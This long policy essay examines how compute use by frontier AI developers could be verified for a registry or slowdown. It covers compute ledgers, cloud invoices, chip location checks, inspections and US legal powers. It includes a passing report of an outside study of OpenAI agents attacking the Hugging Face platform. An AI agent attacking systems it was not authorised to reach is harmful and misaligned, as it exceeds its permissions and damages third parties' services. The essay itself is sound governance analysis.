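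The ledger would look the same if the developer had 10,000 more H100s elsewhere. In 90 days those chips could do 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The auditor therefore needs a source other than the developer for the ledger's first line. The national chip balance is far too imprecise to reveal one company's unreported cluster, but the cloud company's invoices can confirm how many chips it rented to the developer.

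Invoices only help if the auditor has all of them. The auditor can look for a missing contract by comparing the invoices with the developer's total spending on compute. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the extra 10,000 H100s would cost about $43 million for the quarter. An auditor would notice that amount at a small developer but could easily miss it in the accounts of a company that spends billions.

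### Turning workload logs into a public disclosure

In November 2026, members of the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants frontier AI companies to slow down, proposed that companies regularly publish a ledger of this kind, a scheme they call verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how it would work.

A company would first log every workload, including its chip-hours, chip type, time, and the person or account responsible. It would sort the workloads into four categories: R&D, inference for customers, inference for the company's own use, and monitoring. For R&D, it would also record the code, the datasets, and any jobs or AI agents the work started. For inference, it would record the model, the number of tokens, and whether the output was later used in training.

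Next, the company converts the hours to a common unit such as H100-equivalents. Suppose it used 10 million B200-hours for training and 15 million Trainium2-hours to serve customers. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, and 1.5 Trainium2 chips count as one H100, so the company used about 25 million H100-equivalent hours for training and 10 million for customers. Training accounted for 40% of the chip-hours but about 71% of the compute. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion ratios so that readers can check this step.

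The company then uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to separate work that makes its models more capable from work that doesn't. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety, but they admit that the boundary is hard to define. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) adds that accounting rules shouldn't discourage responsible risk management. A company might run fewer safety experiments if those experiments counted against a limit on capabilities work.

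Finally, the company estimates how much of its compute was idle, including spare chips, chips under repair and new racks not yet in use. Dean and Larsen give an example of the result.

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers, with the output later used in training | 2% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other R&D | 4% |
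| Idle | 7% |

The first two rows add up to 66% for capabilities. The company would publish such a breakdown perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Dean and Larsen would first include the breakdown in the safety framework that large developers publish under California's SB 53, then move it to a channel with stronger penalties for false statements, such as financial reports.

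The public would also get descriptions of about 30 projects that the company classified as non-capabilities work. The company would pick them at random, giving projects that used more compute a higher chance of selection. If a share *s* of the compute in this category is mislabelled, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one mislabelled project is about:

*1 − (1 − s)ⁿ*

A sample of 30 projects has a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project if a tenth of the compute is mislabelled, but only a 45% chance if a fiftieth is. Drawing a new sample every two weeks would soon catch mislabelling even at the lower level, provided that readers can recognize a mislabelled project from its description. The company writes the descriptions, so an outside auditor would have to compare them with the logs.

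### The claim of 6% error

Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have a strong incentive to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure, but this figure doesn't come from auditing a real company. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) say that they published it quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

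Dean and Larsen are most worried about mislabelled work and work done on other companies' chips. Both can happen without anyone lying, since staff who know that one category looks better than another may choose it when a case is unclear. Dean and Larsen propose that each company state explicitly that it isn't doing either.

If the error is 6% of all the company's compute, it matters more at larger companies. For the Ohio developer, it is 3.9 million chip-hours a quarter, or 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilization. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, it is 60,000 of them, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 48 days, so an audit that accurate could still miss a secret frontier run at any of the largest developers.

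The same error would be acceptable for checking that a company had made a large change in how it uses compute. Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown reduces the share of compute for capabilities from 66% to 20%, a change much larger than an error of 6 percentage points. The error would be more of a problem for the 15% cap that they use to estimate how much time a slowdown would gain, because a company that reported 15% might be using 21%.

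A trial at one company would provide better evidence than further argument. OpenAI's *Improving verifiability in AI development* describes an early proposal for a smaller trial, in which a lab would measure the compute used in a single project in great detail and report what it learned. A registry office could ask a willing developer to do this for one training run, then check how closely the job logs, invoices and electricity meter readings agree.

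### Anthropic's prospectus

The closest public equivalent to a VCAD disclosure may be the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 and amended on 2 November (The National Law Review, *Anthropic's S-1*, 2026). Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. About 27% of that went to serving paying customers (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% went to training, research and internal use, and at most 7% to free access to Claude models.

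This 66% isn't comparable to the 66% in Dean and Larsen's example, because it includes safety research and the company's everyday use of its own models. The figures are also in dollars, and Anthropic uses chips from four makers without giving the share of each. The half-year's spending would pay for about 1.03 million H100-equivalents running continuously at an assumed $2 per H100-equivalent hour, or 690,000 at $3.

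The prospectus has an advantage over a voluntary report because US securities law makes a company liable for false statements in it. A registry could use the spending total to check the number of chips Anthropic reports, but not to check a training run, because Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how much goes to training, research and customers.

### Other ways to check

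The next table compares other checks. The readiness assessments mostly follow Scher and Thiergart's 2024 review, so some of the hardware may have improved since.

| Check | What it can establish | Main cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Sharing customer data that providers already hold | Records exist |
| Use registry (a brief log of every job) | Whether declared jobs account for the declared chips' time | Keeping a consistent log | Possible now |
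| Full training records, partly rerun | Whether a job was what the company declared | Access to code and data, and a data center that both sides trust | Trusted data centers still needed |
| Chip location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Secure hardware in or beside each chip | Better chip security needed |
| Power measurements | Whether chips were busy | Meters at the site | Meters exist, but identifying the work is hard |
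| Network limits | That a group of chips can't efficiently join a larger training run | Equipment changes and monitoring | Feasible with small changes to existing technology |
| On-site inspection | How many chips are present | Staff and physical access | Possible now, with the owner's consent |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything that employees know | Protection from retaliation | Possible now |

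### Cloud providers as witnesses

Cloud providers can help check a developer's report because they have their own records of what the developer rented. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares their role to that of banks and airlines, which already have to verify customers' identities and keep records for the authorities. Cloud providers collect billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. The paper argues that this is probably enough to estimate how much compute a job used and to judge whether it was a large training run or inference.

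In the Ohio example, the cloud company could confirm the 64.8 million chip-hours and perhaps when the training run started and ended. Without access to the developer's code and data, it couldn't check what data the developer used or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Customers could also disguise the type of work they were running, and Heim and colleagues say methods of classifying it still need to become harder to evade.

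Cloud records are much weaker evidence when the provider and the developer are the same company. Google can't independently confirm what Google DeepMind reports, and some developers run their own data centers. Heim and colleagues want the same rules to apply to internal use, but in these cases a registry would need evidence from someone else, such as the chip seller or an auditor.

Providers also have no obligation to share these records with a voluntary registry. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, the US export rule on remote access pressures data centers abroad to answer questions about their customers, but it doesn't cover data centers in the United States. A domestic registry could ask each developer to authorize its cloud providers to confirm the number of chips, their type and the dates. Any refusal would also be worth recording.

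### How detailed the records must be

A use registry might have one line for each job, listing the chips, the times, the user and the type of work. A full training record would include the code, the data and copies of the model saved during training. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers the amount and allocation of compute verifiable now or in the near future. That is encouraging for a use registry, which doesn't need much more.

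*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* is a proposal for an agreement between rival states that distrust each other. Its author expects that checking only a model's total training compute, or the split between training and inference, would not be enough. The proposed system would instead tap the data center's network, repeat some of the calculations and physically monitor the equipment.

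A verifier can check a developer's report by repeating a small part of the training run. Suppose the developer divides its declared run of 38 million chip-hours into 10,000 segments and saves the model at the start of each. The verifier picks 60 segments at random, reruns them from the saved copies with the same code and data, and compares the results. If 5% of the segments were false, the verifier would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them, by the formula used earlier for projects. The reruns would take only 228,000 chip-hours. Results from an honest run may also differ slightly, for example because chips add numbers in a different order, so the verifier has to allow for small mismatches.

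Choosing where to do the reruns is difficult because the developer won't want its code and data to leave its premises, and the verifier can't trust a machine that the developer controls. Scher and Thiergart call for data centers that both sides trust, but say these would be hard to achieve. For a domestic registry, an auditor working on isolated machines at the developer's site might be good enough, since the registry doesn't have to convince a foreign rival.

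None of these checks finds chips at an unknown site. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a related draft, describes secret data centers as a very important problem but leaves them outside its proposal. It suggests that the solutions are more political than technical.

### Measurements from the chips and the building

A chip location check relies on the speed of light. A server at a known address sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip can't be more than 300 km from the server. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area. An inspector doesn't need to visit the site, and the owner doesn't have to reveal the exact building.

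The check fails if someone extracts the key, because another device could then reply in the chip's place. A successful check also shows only where the chip is, so an owner could pass it every day while using the chip for an undeclared run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. Together, these processors could certify that training a model took less than a given amount of compute without revealing the exact figure. The authors are confident that some version is feasible, but several technical problems remain.

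An auditor can use power meters to check the ledger's idle entry. If the company says that 3,000 chips were switched off for a month but the building's power use didn't fall, the auditor has good reason to ask why. Meters are less useful when a company is trying to disguise training as inference, or the reverse. Scher and Thiergart think the two would probably be difficult to tell apart in that case.

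Scher and Thiergart consider limits on network speed more promising. They suggest groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. When separate groups train a model together, they have to exchange updates to its parameters. For a model with 400 billion parameters at two bytes each, one full exchange is 800 GB, which would take more than nine days over a connection limited to 1 MB per second. The same connection could carry about 250,000 tokens of text per second, at roughly four bytes each, so the chips could still serve customers.

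The limit needs a wide margin because developers can compress updates or exchange them less often. It is also a lot to ask of a volunteer, since the owner could no longer use those chips for large training runs. A registry could accept the limit as evidence from a company that says a site is only for inference, but shouldn't expect it at other sites.

### Inspectors and employees

Inspectors can count chips without new technology. The Ohio site's 50,000 H100s would fill 6,250 eight-chip servers, and an inspector could check a random sample against the owner's list of serial numbers. If 1% of the listed servers were missing, checking 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Security cameras could then show whether any servers leave. A count can also reveal discrepancies that sales records alone would not. When Nvidia took inventory at Megaspeed's sites, it found far fewer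 chips than Megaspeed had reportedly imported.

Inspectors count chips only at the sites a company invites them to, so they won't find a site it hasn't disclosed. Employees may know about such a site, a mislabeled project, or a cloud contract the company left out of its report. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective for checking a wide range of claims. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that protected interviews might be enough to verify how a company uses its compute if the government imposed harsh penalties for lying, though the group prefers auditors with extensive internal access.

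A voluntary registry can't impose those penalties or guarantee the protection. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed their account. Such a dispute may discourage employees from talking to an auditor. A company that wants its report to be credible could promise in writing that staff may answer the auditor's questions.

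### Trade secrets and customers' privacy

The records most useful to an auditor are often the ones companies most want to protect. A training record could help a competitor copy a model, and inference logs may contain customers' private conversations. Anthropic and OpenAI fear that outside assessors could pass technical secrets to competitors, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which cites Reuters.

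One answer is to keep less information. Heim and colleagues would have cloud providers collect only high-level data, most of which they already have. Dean and Larsen would have the company log the number of tokens, but not the text, when a customer's contract forbids keeping it. The auditor can still add up the chip-hours used for those customers but has less evidence that the customers were real, and would need to check their accounts and payments.

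Companies can also show the auditor more than they publish. An auditor could examine the job logs on the company's premises and release only the shares in Dean and Larsen's table. Even those shares could help a competitor, since a sudden rise in training might suggest that a new model is coming. Officials could receive the current figures in confidence and let the company publish them a few months later. That would protect the company and keep the registry fast enough for early warning.

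Technical methods might eventually reduce how much the auditor has to see. At the *AViD Workshop 2026*, Koen van der Veen of the nonprofit OpenMined discussed audits in which developers don't share their models with the auditors. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues urge the US government to speed up work on technology for verifying agreements between parties that distrust each other. A registry that starts next year will mostly have to rely on contracts and trusted people.

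It matters who has the final say over the auditor's report. RBC-Ukraine says Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new outside evaluators, although the evaluators choose their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI says it usually removes confidential information. OpenAI also changed the structure, tone and emphasis of an outside report on how its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, though the researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for fully independent assessments.

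A compute ledger is easier to protect from this kind of editing than a long report on a model's behavior. The contract could let the company remove project names and technical details but not change the number of chips, the unexplained chip-hours or the auditor's opinion. The auditor could then send those three items directly to the registry office.

### What companies have agreed to so far

American AI companies have accepted several forms of outside scrutiny, but these concern how models behave. After an executive order in June 2026, the federal government set up a voluntary framework for testing models before release. Testing can show what a model can do, but it doesn't account for the developer's other chips or reveal training runs that never lead to a release.

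On 29 September, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. They agreed to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. The controls cover capabilities, alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) and unauthorized access to other systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The controls don't include counting chips or recording how companies use them.

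The accord creates no legal requirement and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method. Two companies could therefore comply and still produce reports that nobody can compare. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor for model safety by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. That report doesn't mention compute either.

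Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the pledge in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed it. In October OpenAI was still finalizing contracts, and CNBC reported that questions about funding, access and reporting lines were unresolved. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators have no uniform rules and face potential conflicts of interest.

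A registry could still use these arrangements to check what companies report. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could add a quarterly compute ledger to what the external auditor checks. An embedded evaluator with access to job logs could compare a sample of ledger entries with the jobs that were run. But the evaluators CNBC names, such as METR and Apollo Research, specialize in testing models. Checking a ledger also requires people who can read cloud contracts and count servers, so a company that agreed to the check would probably need to hire a second firm.

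## Legal powers that already exist

US agencies can already demand some of the information a registry needs without consent. Laws on defense production, energy, the grid and exports each let an agency demand part of it, though Congress wrote none of them with AI training in mind.

| Power | Who holds it | Whom it can reach | Main legal weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | The president, through the Commerce Department | Companies that make up US industry | Routine AI reporting may go beyond a defense study |
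| Federal Energy Administration Act | EIA | Owners and operators of facilities that use a lot of energy | The questions have to concern energy |
| Federal Power Act, reliability section | Federal energy regulator and the reliability body it oversees | Users of the high-voltage grid | Excludes local distribution |
| Grid operators' rules | Regional grid operators, with federal approval | Utilities, which report on their customers | States control retail service |
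| Export Control Reform Act | The Commerce Department | Exporters of controlled chips | Doesn't cover chips that stay in the country |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president, through the Commerce Department | Cloud providers with foreign customers | Needs a declared emergency and a foreign interest |
| Conditions on public benefits | The agency that grants the benefit | Companies that want it | The condition has to relate to the benefit |

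### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that the president could get industry to supply the military. Section 705 lets the president require reports, inspect records and issue subpoenas, and expressly covers studies of whether US industry can support national defense. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out these studies as industrial-base surveys, which companies must answer. A court can order a company to comply, and willful refusal carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

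The Act limits publication of confidential answers but doesn't restrict their use to statistics, so an official could read a company's answer and contact the company about a training run.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on this power. It told Commerce to collect reports on the most powerful models and on very large clusters, including each cluster's location and total computing power. In January 2024 BIS sent a first survey to major developers and compute providers. BIS calls it a pilot, but the law firm WSGR describes it as mandatory and says companies had sent their initial responses by September 2024.

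BIS then proposed to make the reporting permanent. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) presents the proposal as an amendment to the bureau's existing survey regulations. A US company would have had to notify BIS if it did either of the following, or planned to within six months:

- carry out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations
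- acquire, develop or come to possess a cluster with a peak above 10²⁰ operations per second and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second

BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to qualify. Each would have received a questionnaire and had 30 days to answer it, then seven days to answer any follow-up questions, according to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The company would then have reported changes every quarter. If it stopped training large models, it would have had to file for seven more quarters to confirm that it had nothing new to report, so a single large run could have required about two years of reports.

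WSGR expected the questions to cover computing capacity, clusters a company owned or planned to acquire, cybersecurity, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous. BIS planned a separate survey of models trained mainly on biological sequences, with a threshold of 10²³ operations. The survey would have covered some of the small specialized models that a threshold of 10²⁶ misses.

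In the Ohio example, the developer would have had to tell BIS about a run of more than 10²⁶ operations up to six months in advance. The cloud company that owns the chips would have had no duty to report, because its clusters are below the threshold, so BIS would have had no report from the owner to check against the developer's.

Newer chips would bring many more owners under the rule. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit speeds but only about 40,000 B200s, which need less than 90 MW of IT power. The proposed threshold also didn't name a number format, and at 8-bit speeds half as many chips would be enough. A government that revived the proposal would have to specify one, or two owners with identical clusters could reach different conclusions about whether to report.

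### What remains after the revocation

BIS took comments on the proposed rule until 11 October 2024 but hadn't issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025. Three days later, Trump told agencies to review what they had done under the order and to suspend or rescind anything that conflicted with his own AI policy. A proposed rule isn't binding, so companies don't have to file the quarterly reports.

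The revocation ended the instruction to Commerce but didn't change the Act. BIS sent its January 2024 survey before proposing any AI-specific rule. A later administration could therefore send another one-time survey without finalizing the rule proposed in 2024.

A regulator that wanted to use the survey power in section 705 of the Defense Production Act would first have to check that it was in force. The section is temporary, and a 2018 law set it to expire on 30 September 2025 unless Congress extended it. A company that received a survey during a gap between extensions would have an easy defense for not answering.

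The harder legal dispute is whether a defense law can support routine reports on commercial AI. The first argument that it can is that the law's text expressly allows studies of industry's capabilities. Alan Estevez, then the Commerce official in charge of BIS, said the proposal would build on the bureau's "long history conducting defense industrial base surveys". Commerce also suggested that the answers could guide government funding and help bring AI models into the defense industry, both conventional reasons for such a survey.

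Opponents object that a study ends, whereas this duty would have continued for as long as a company trained large models. They also see mandatory reports on safety tests as a way to regulate a commercial product without new legislation. Two lines of Supreme Court decisions help their case. The court ruled in June 2024 that judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. It has also required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political importance.

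No court has ruled on using the Act for AI reporting. The objection seems stronger against the questions about safety tests than against the questions about compute. An industrial-base survey would ordinarily cover how many chips a company has, where they are and how quickly it could get more. A registry office could ask for those facts once a year and leave out the red-team results, which a compute registry doesn't need.

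Commerce should also explain why it can't get the data elsewhere. Section 705 requires the government to define a survey's scope and purpose in advance and to make sure that no other agency has adequate data. A company could argue that EIA's new data center survey already provides the data, but EIA's confidentiality rules are a good counterargument.

### EIA and large energy users

EIA's authority comes from the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974. According to the senators' letter to the agency, published by Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office, the act lets EIA require energy figures "and related data" from facilities engaged in "major energy consumption". EIA's mandatory forms have listed civil penalties of more than $10,000 a day for companies that don't respond.

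The law covers whoever owns or operates the facility. That clearly includes the property company in Ohio, and probably the cloud company, whose chips use most of the electricity. The law is much harder to apply to the developer in California, which only rents the chips remotely. EIA could defend asking how many AI chips of each model a building contains, because the chips drive its power demand. Asking for the number of operations in a particular training run would be harder to defend, because that number has a much weaker connection to energy.

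EIA needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995 before it can penalize anyone for not answering. The Act applies when a federal agency asks ten or more people or companies the same questions. The agency publishes a notice and takes comments for 60 days, then publishes a second notice and sends the form to the White House budget office. If the office approves the form, it assigns a control number that is valid for up to three years. The agency can't penalize a company for ignoring a form that lacks a valid number.

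A registry office would have difficulty avoiding this process by questioning only the nine largest chip owners. The budget office's rules presume that a request to all or most of an industry involves at least ten companies, even if fewer receive it. The registry office could argue that nine companies aren't most of the industry, but they would probably hold well over 70% of the compute.

The ordinary approval process takes months. EIA's *Agency Information Collection Extension with changes* opened a 60-day comment period on its manufacturing survey in February 2026, and EIA published the second notice in May. At that pace, EIA would publish the second notice for its data center survey, Form EIA-872, in late February or March 2027, and approval would be unlikely before April.

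The 2018 statistical confidentiality law would keep individual answers to the survey out of a registry. An employee who willfully discloses a protected answer faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, which deters officials from sharing answers informally with a regulator.

EIA doesn't protect every form this way. It publishes most of what individual utilities report on Form EIA-861, its annual survey of electricity sales. On some other forms, it warns companies that it has to give their answers to federal agencies that request them for official use. EIA could put a site's location, operator and IT capacity on a separate form with those weaker protections and keep the more sensitive answers under the 2018 law. Supporters of a registry should propose this during the comment period, because once companies have answered under a promise of statistical confidentiality, EIA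 can't relax it for those answers.

### How the crypto-mining survey failed

In early 2024 EIA tried to save time by using an emergency procedure for a compulsory survey of cryptocurrency miners. The Paperwork Reduction Act lets the budget office approve a form for up to six months without the usual comment periods. The requesting agency has to show that it can't wait, for example because delay would probably harm the public or because something unexpected has happened.

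Two crypto-mining companies sued, claiming the survey was rushed and invasive, according to CNA. A federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked it, and EIA then dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. The agreement ended the case before any court decided whether the 1974 law lets EIA question miners, so the agency's power under that law is unchanged.

An AI registry would be open to the same complaint if its only emergency was the industry's rapid growth. Companies announce large data centers years before they open, so it is hard to call them unexpected. A serious incident might justify a short emergency survey of the companies involved. An agency could prepare by getting ordinary approval in advance for a brief form that it would use only after an incident.

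The destruction of the miners' answers also matters for how a registry stores data. If officials had copied the figures into a larger registry, they would have had to find and remove every one, which is easy when each figure is stored with its source. They would also have had to change any estimates calculated from those figures.

EIA appears to have learned from the case. *Energy Information Administration announces plans for a mandatory data center survey* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, quotes the agency's commitment to put the new survey through notice and public comment. The emergency route was supposed to produce data within weeks, but EIA won't have a mandatory data center survey until at least 2027.

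### Lists of large electricity users

Grid authorities have their own reasons to find data centers. Some sites can cut their power demand almost instantly, which disturbs the voltage on the surrounding grid. Three federal measures from late 2026 would help identify these sites.

| Measure | Who reports | Which sites | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM's Large Load Registry | Utilities | 50 MW or more | Approved, with a start date of 12 October |
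| Registration with NERC | Data center companies themselves | 50 MW or more, supplied at 100 kV or more | Proposed |
| Changes to Form EIA-861 | Utilities | Sites that mainly house computing equipment | Passed by Congress and awaiting signature |

The size and voltage thresholds come from 商傳媒. PJM's list has the firmest legal basis because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) accepted the rule requiring utilities to report customers who use large amounts of electricity at one site, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*.

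At a PUE of 1.2, a site that draws 50 MW can power a cluster of 30,000 H100s, or about 19,000 B200s, which could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 60 days. The list should therefore include nearly every grid-connected site in PJM's region that could complete such a run in a few months. Like other utility records, it will miss sites that generate all their own power.

PJM is a grid company, not a government agency, so a registry office would need access to its list. FERC could ask PJM for the data, but a registry office elsewhere in the government would probably need an agreement that kept customers' details confidential.

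The same case shows the limits of FERC's authority. PJM had also wanted to make large new users bring extra power or lose supply first in an emergency. FERC rejected those parts because states decide which customers to cut off and how to set their rates. A rule that only requires information is legally safer, as long as compliance doesn't become a condition for retail service.

Lists may also differ by region. In June 2026 FERC ordered six grid operators to justify or change their rules for large users. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes their answers, which set different size thresholds and don't create a national standard. ERCOT isn't among the six, because most of the Texas grid is outside FERC's authority over rates and service.

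The second measure would reach Texas, since federal reliability rules apply there. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes those rules, and FERC oversees it. According to The National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026), FERC ordered NERC on 16 July 2026 to propose standards for "computational loads", such as data centers and crypto mines, and to revise its procedures so that the companies concerned must register. The proposed standards and revised procedures are due by 31 December. NERC has since sent FERC standards for sites of at least 50 MW, 商傳媒 reports, but they won't be binding until FERC approves them.

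Until now, these rules have mostly treated data centers as ordinary customers, and only the companies that generate and deliver electricity have had to register. POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* says the order makes it possible to hold data centers directly accountable. Violating reliability standards can bring fines of more than $1 million a day. NERC publishes the names of the companies on its register, so this measure might produce a public list of companies with large data centers.

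A data center company could challenge its registration in court. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over "all users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system", as quoted in The National Law Review's *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (2026). The article suggests that this may be FERC's first attempt to apply this authority to a category of electricity consumers. A data center connected directly to a high-voltage line looks like a user of the system. The company has a stronger case against registration if its data center gets power from a local utility's lower-voltage network, because the law excludes local distribution. The proposed 100 kV limit would avoid this dispute for most such sites, but only by leaving them off the register.

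NERC would collect data on a site's electrical behavior, from which officials may learn more than they would from the site's size. In a large training run, thousands of chips tend to pause and resume together, so the site's power demand can swing within seconds. If the standards required fast power measurements, the records might show when a large run was under way. But a company can smooth out these swings with batteries or software, and NERC would have no reason to ask which developer was responsible.

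The third measure is in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a bill mainly about energy permits. Congress passed it on 1 December 2026, as EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026) reported, and Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026) said the president was expected to sign it. The bill would have EIA add computing sites to Form EIA-861, according to 商傳媒. Utilities' sales figures would then show data centers separately from offices and shops.

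The version of the bill released in September defines a "data center entity" as an end-user, or a group of end-users at one location, whose main purpose is to house computing equipment, according to The Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026). Including groups is useful because otherwise a building with twenty tenants might not count. The definition excludes computing equipment that merely supports a factory or another business.

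Utilities fill out Form EIA-861, so it does not depend on data center companies agreeing to respond. It may also reveal more than the data center survey, because EIA publishes figures for each utility. If a small utility serves only one data center, its figures would show that site's electricity use. But the form is annual and EIA needs the budget office's approval to change it, so the figures will probably arrive more than a year after the electricity is used.

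### Export licenses

Commerce can ask for far more information about exported chips. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a company that needs a license must name the buyer and the final user and describe the goods. BIS can attach conditions to the license, including regular reports, and exporters must keep records for five years. Willful violations can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

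A license could, for example, require the buyer of 10,000 B200s for a data center in Malaysia to report every quarter how many are still there and which customers use more than 1,000 of them. That would have helped detect the re-exports that Malaysia's trade minister described. BIS would still depend on the buyer's honesty, although it could send an inspector if the host government agreed.

These conditions are also harder to challenge in court than EIA's emergency survey was, because the 2018 Act exempts most export decisions from the usual lawsuits over agency procedure. A company that objects to a condition can decline the license.

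Export licensing misses most chips, because most AI compute ends up in the United States. BIS might try to make chip makers report their domestic sales in return for export licenses, but a company could argue that those sales are unrelated to the export. The November 2026 rule on remote access has the same gap.

### Identifying cloud customers

In 2023, a Chinese company that couldn't buy a controlled chip could still legally rent one through a cloud provider. Heim and Egan (2023) advised the Commerce Department on this remote access in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. They argued that cloud access was easier to supervise than exported chips, because a provider can see how much each customer uses and cut off access at any time.

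The 2023 executive order required Commerce to make US cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The initial threshold was 10²⁶ operations. Foreign companies that resell US cloud services would have had to identify their customers too. Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 but hadn't completed it when Trump revoked the order a year later.

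Part of the proposal was based on a separate order, which Trump signed in January 2021 in response to cyberattacks launched from US servers. That order called for cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Commerce could finish the verification rules without the 2023 order, but it would need a new instruction or another legal basis for the reports on AI training.

Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Once the president has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, the Act lets the government regulate transactions in which a foreigner has an interest and require sworn reports about them. The penalties are similar to those for export violations. A provider could challenge a rule that covered purely domestic customers or required reports that had little to do with the declared emergency.

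This seriously limits a domestic registry because it leaves out US developers that rent from US cloud companies. Providers would still have to check every customer's identity to find out which ones were foreign, so they would also hold verified records of their domestic customers. A developer could authorize its provider to share its records with the registry.

A customer could also avoid the threshold by dividing its work among providers. If a foreign developer does 4 × 10²⁵ operations at each of three cloud providers, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, but no provider sees a reportable run. Heim and Egan recommend that providers share information about customers who are approaching the threshold. Providers could use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the names their lists have in common without revealing the others.

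Heim and Egan also want Commerce to collect, every six months, the total compute that providers rent to each region of the world. A sudden rise in small rentals from one country could be a sign that developers there are splitting up large runs. The totals wouldn't identify anyone, so providers might supply them voluntarily, and a registry could use them to estimate how much US compute serves foreign users.

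### Reporting in exchange for public benefits

A government can also ask for information in return for something a company wants. The company agrees to the terms in advance, which makes a later lawsuit less likely to succeed, and the agency can withdraw the benefit if the company doesn't report. ERCOT's audit got its high response rate in much the same way, because developers needed permission to connect to the grid.

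Tax relief is probably the best opportunity. Most US states exempt data center equipment from sales tax, and they could make the exemption conditional on reporting compute. At a tax rate of 6%, the exemption on 50,000 H100s bought for $26,000 each is worth $78 million. Few companies would give up that much money to avoid filing a short annual form.

The exemption also goes to whoever buys the chips, so a state that made it conditional on reporting would receive reports from the cloud company in Ohio as well as the landlord. The state could ask for the number of chips of each model, the date of installation and any later removal. The reporting duty should be in a separate incentive agreement that allows the state to share the answers, since tax secrecy laws often prevent officials from passing on what a company writes in a tax return.

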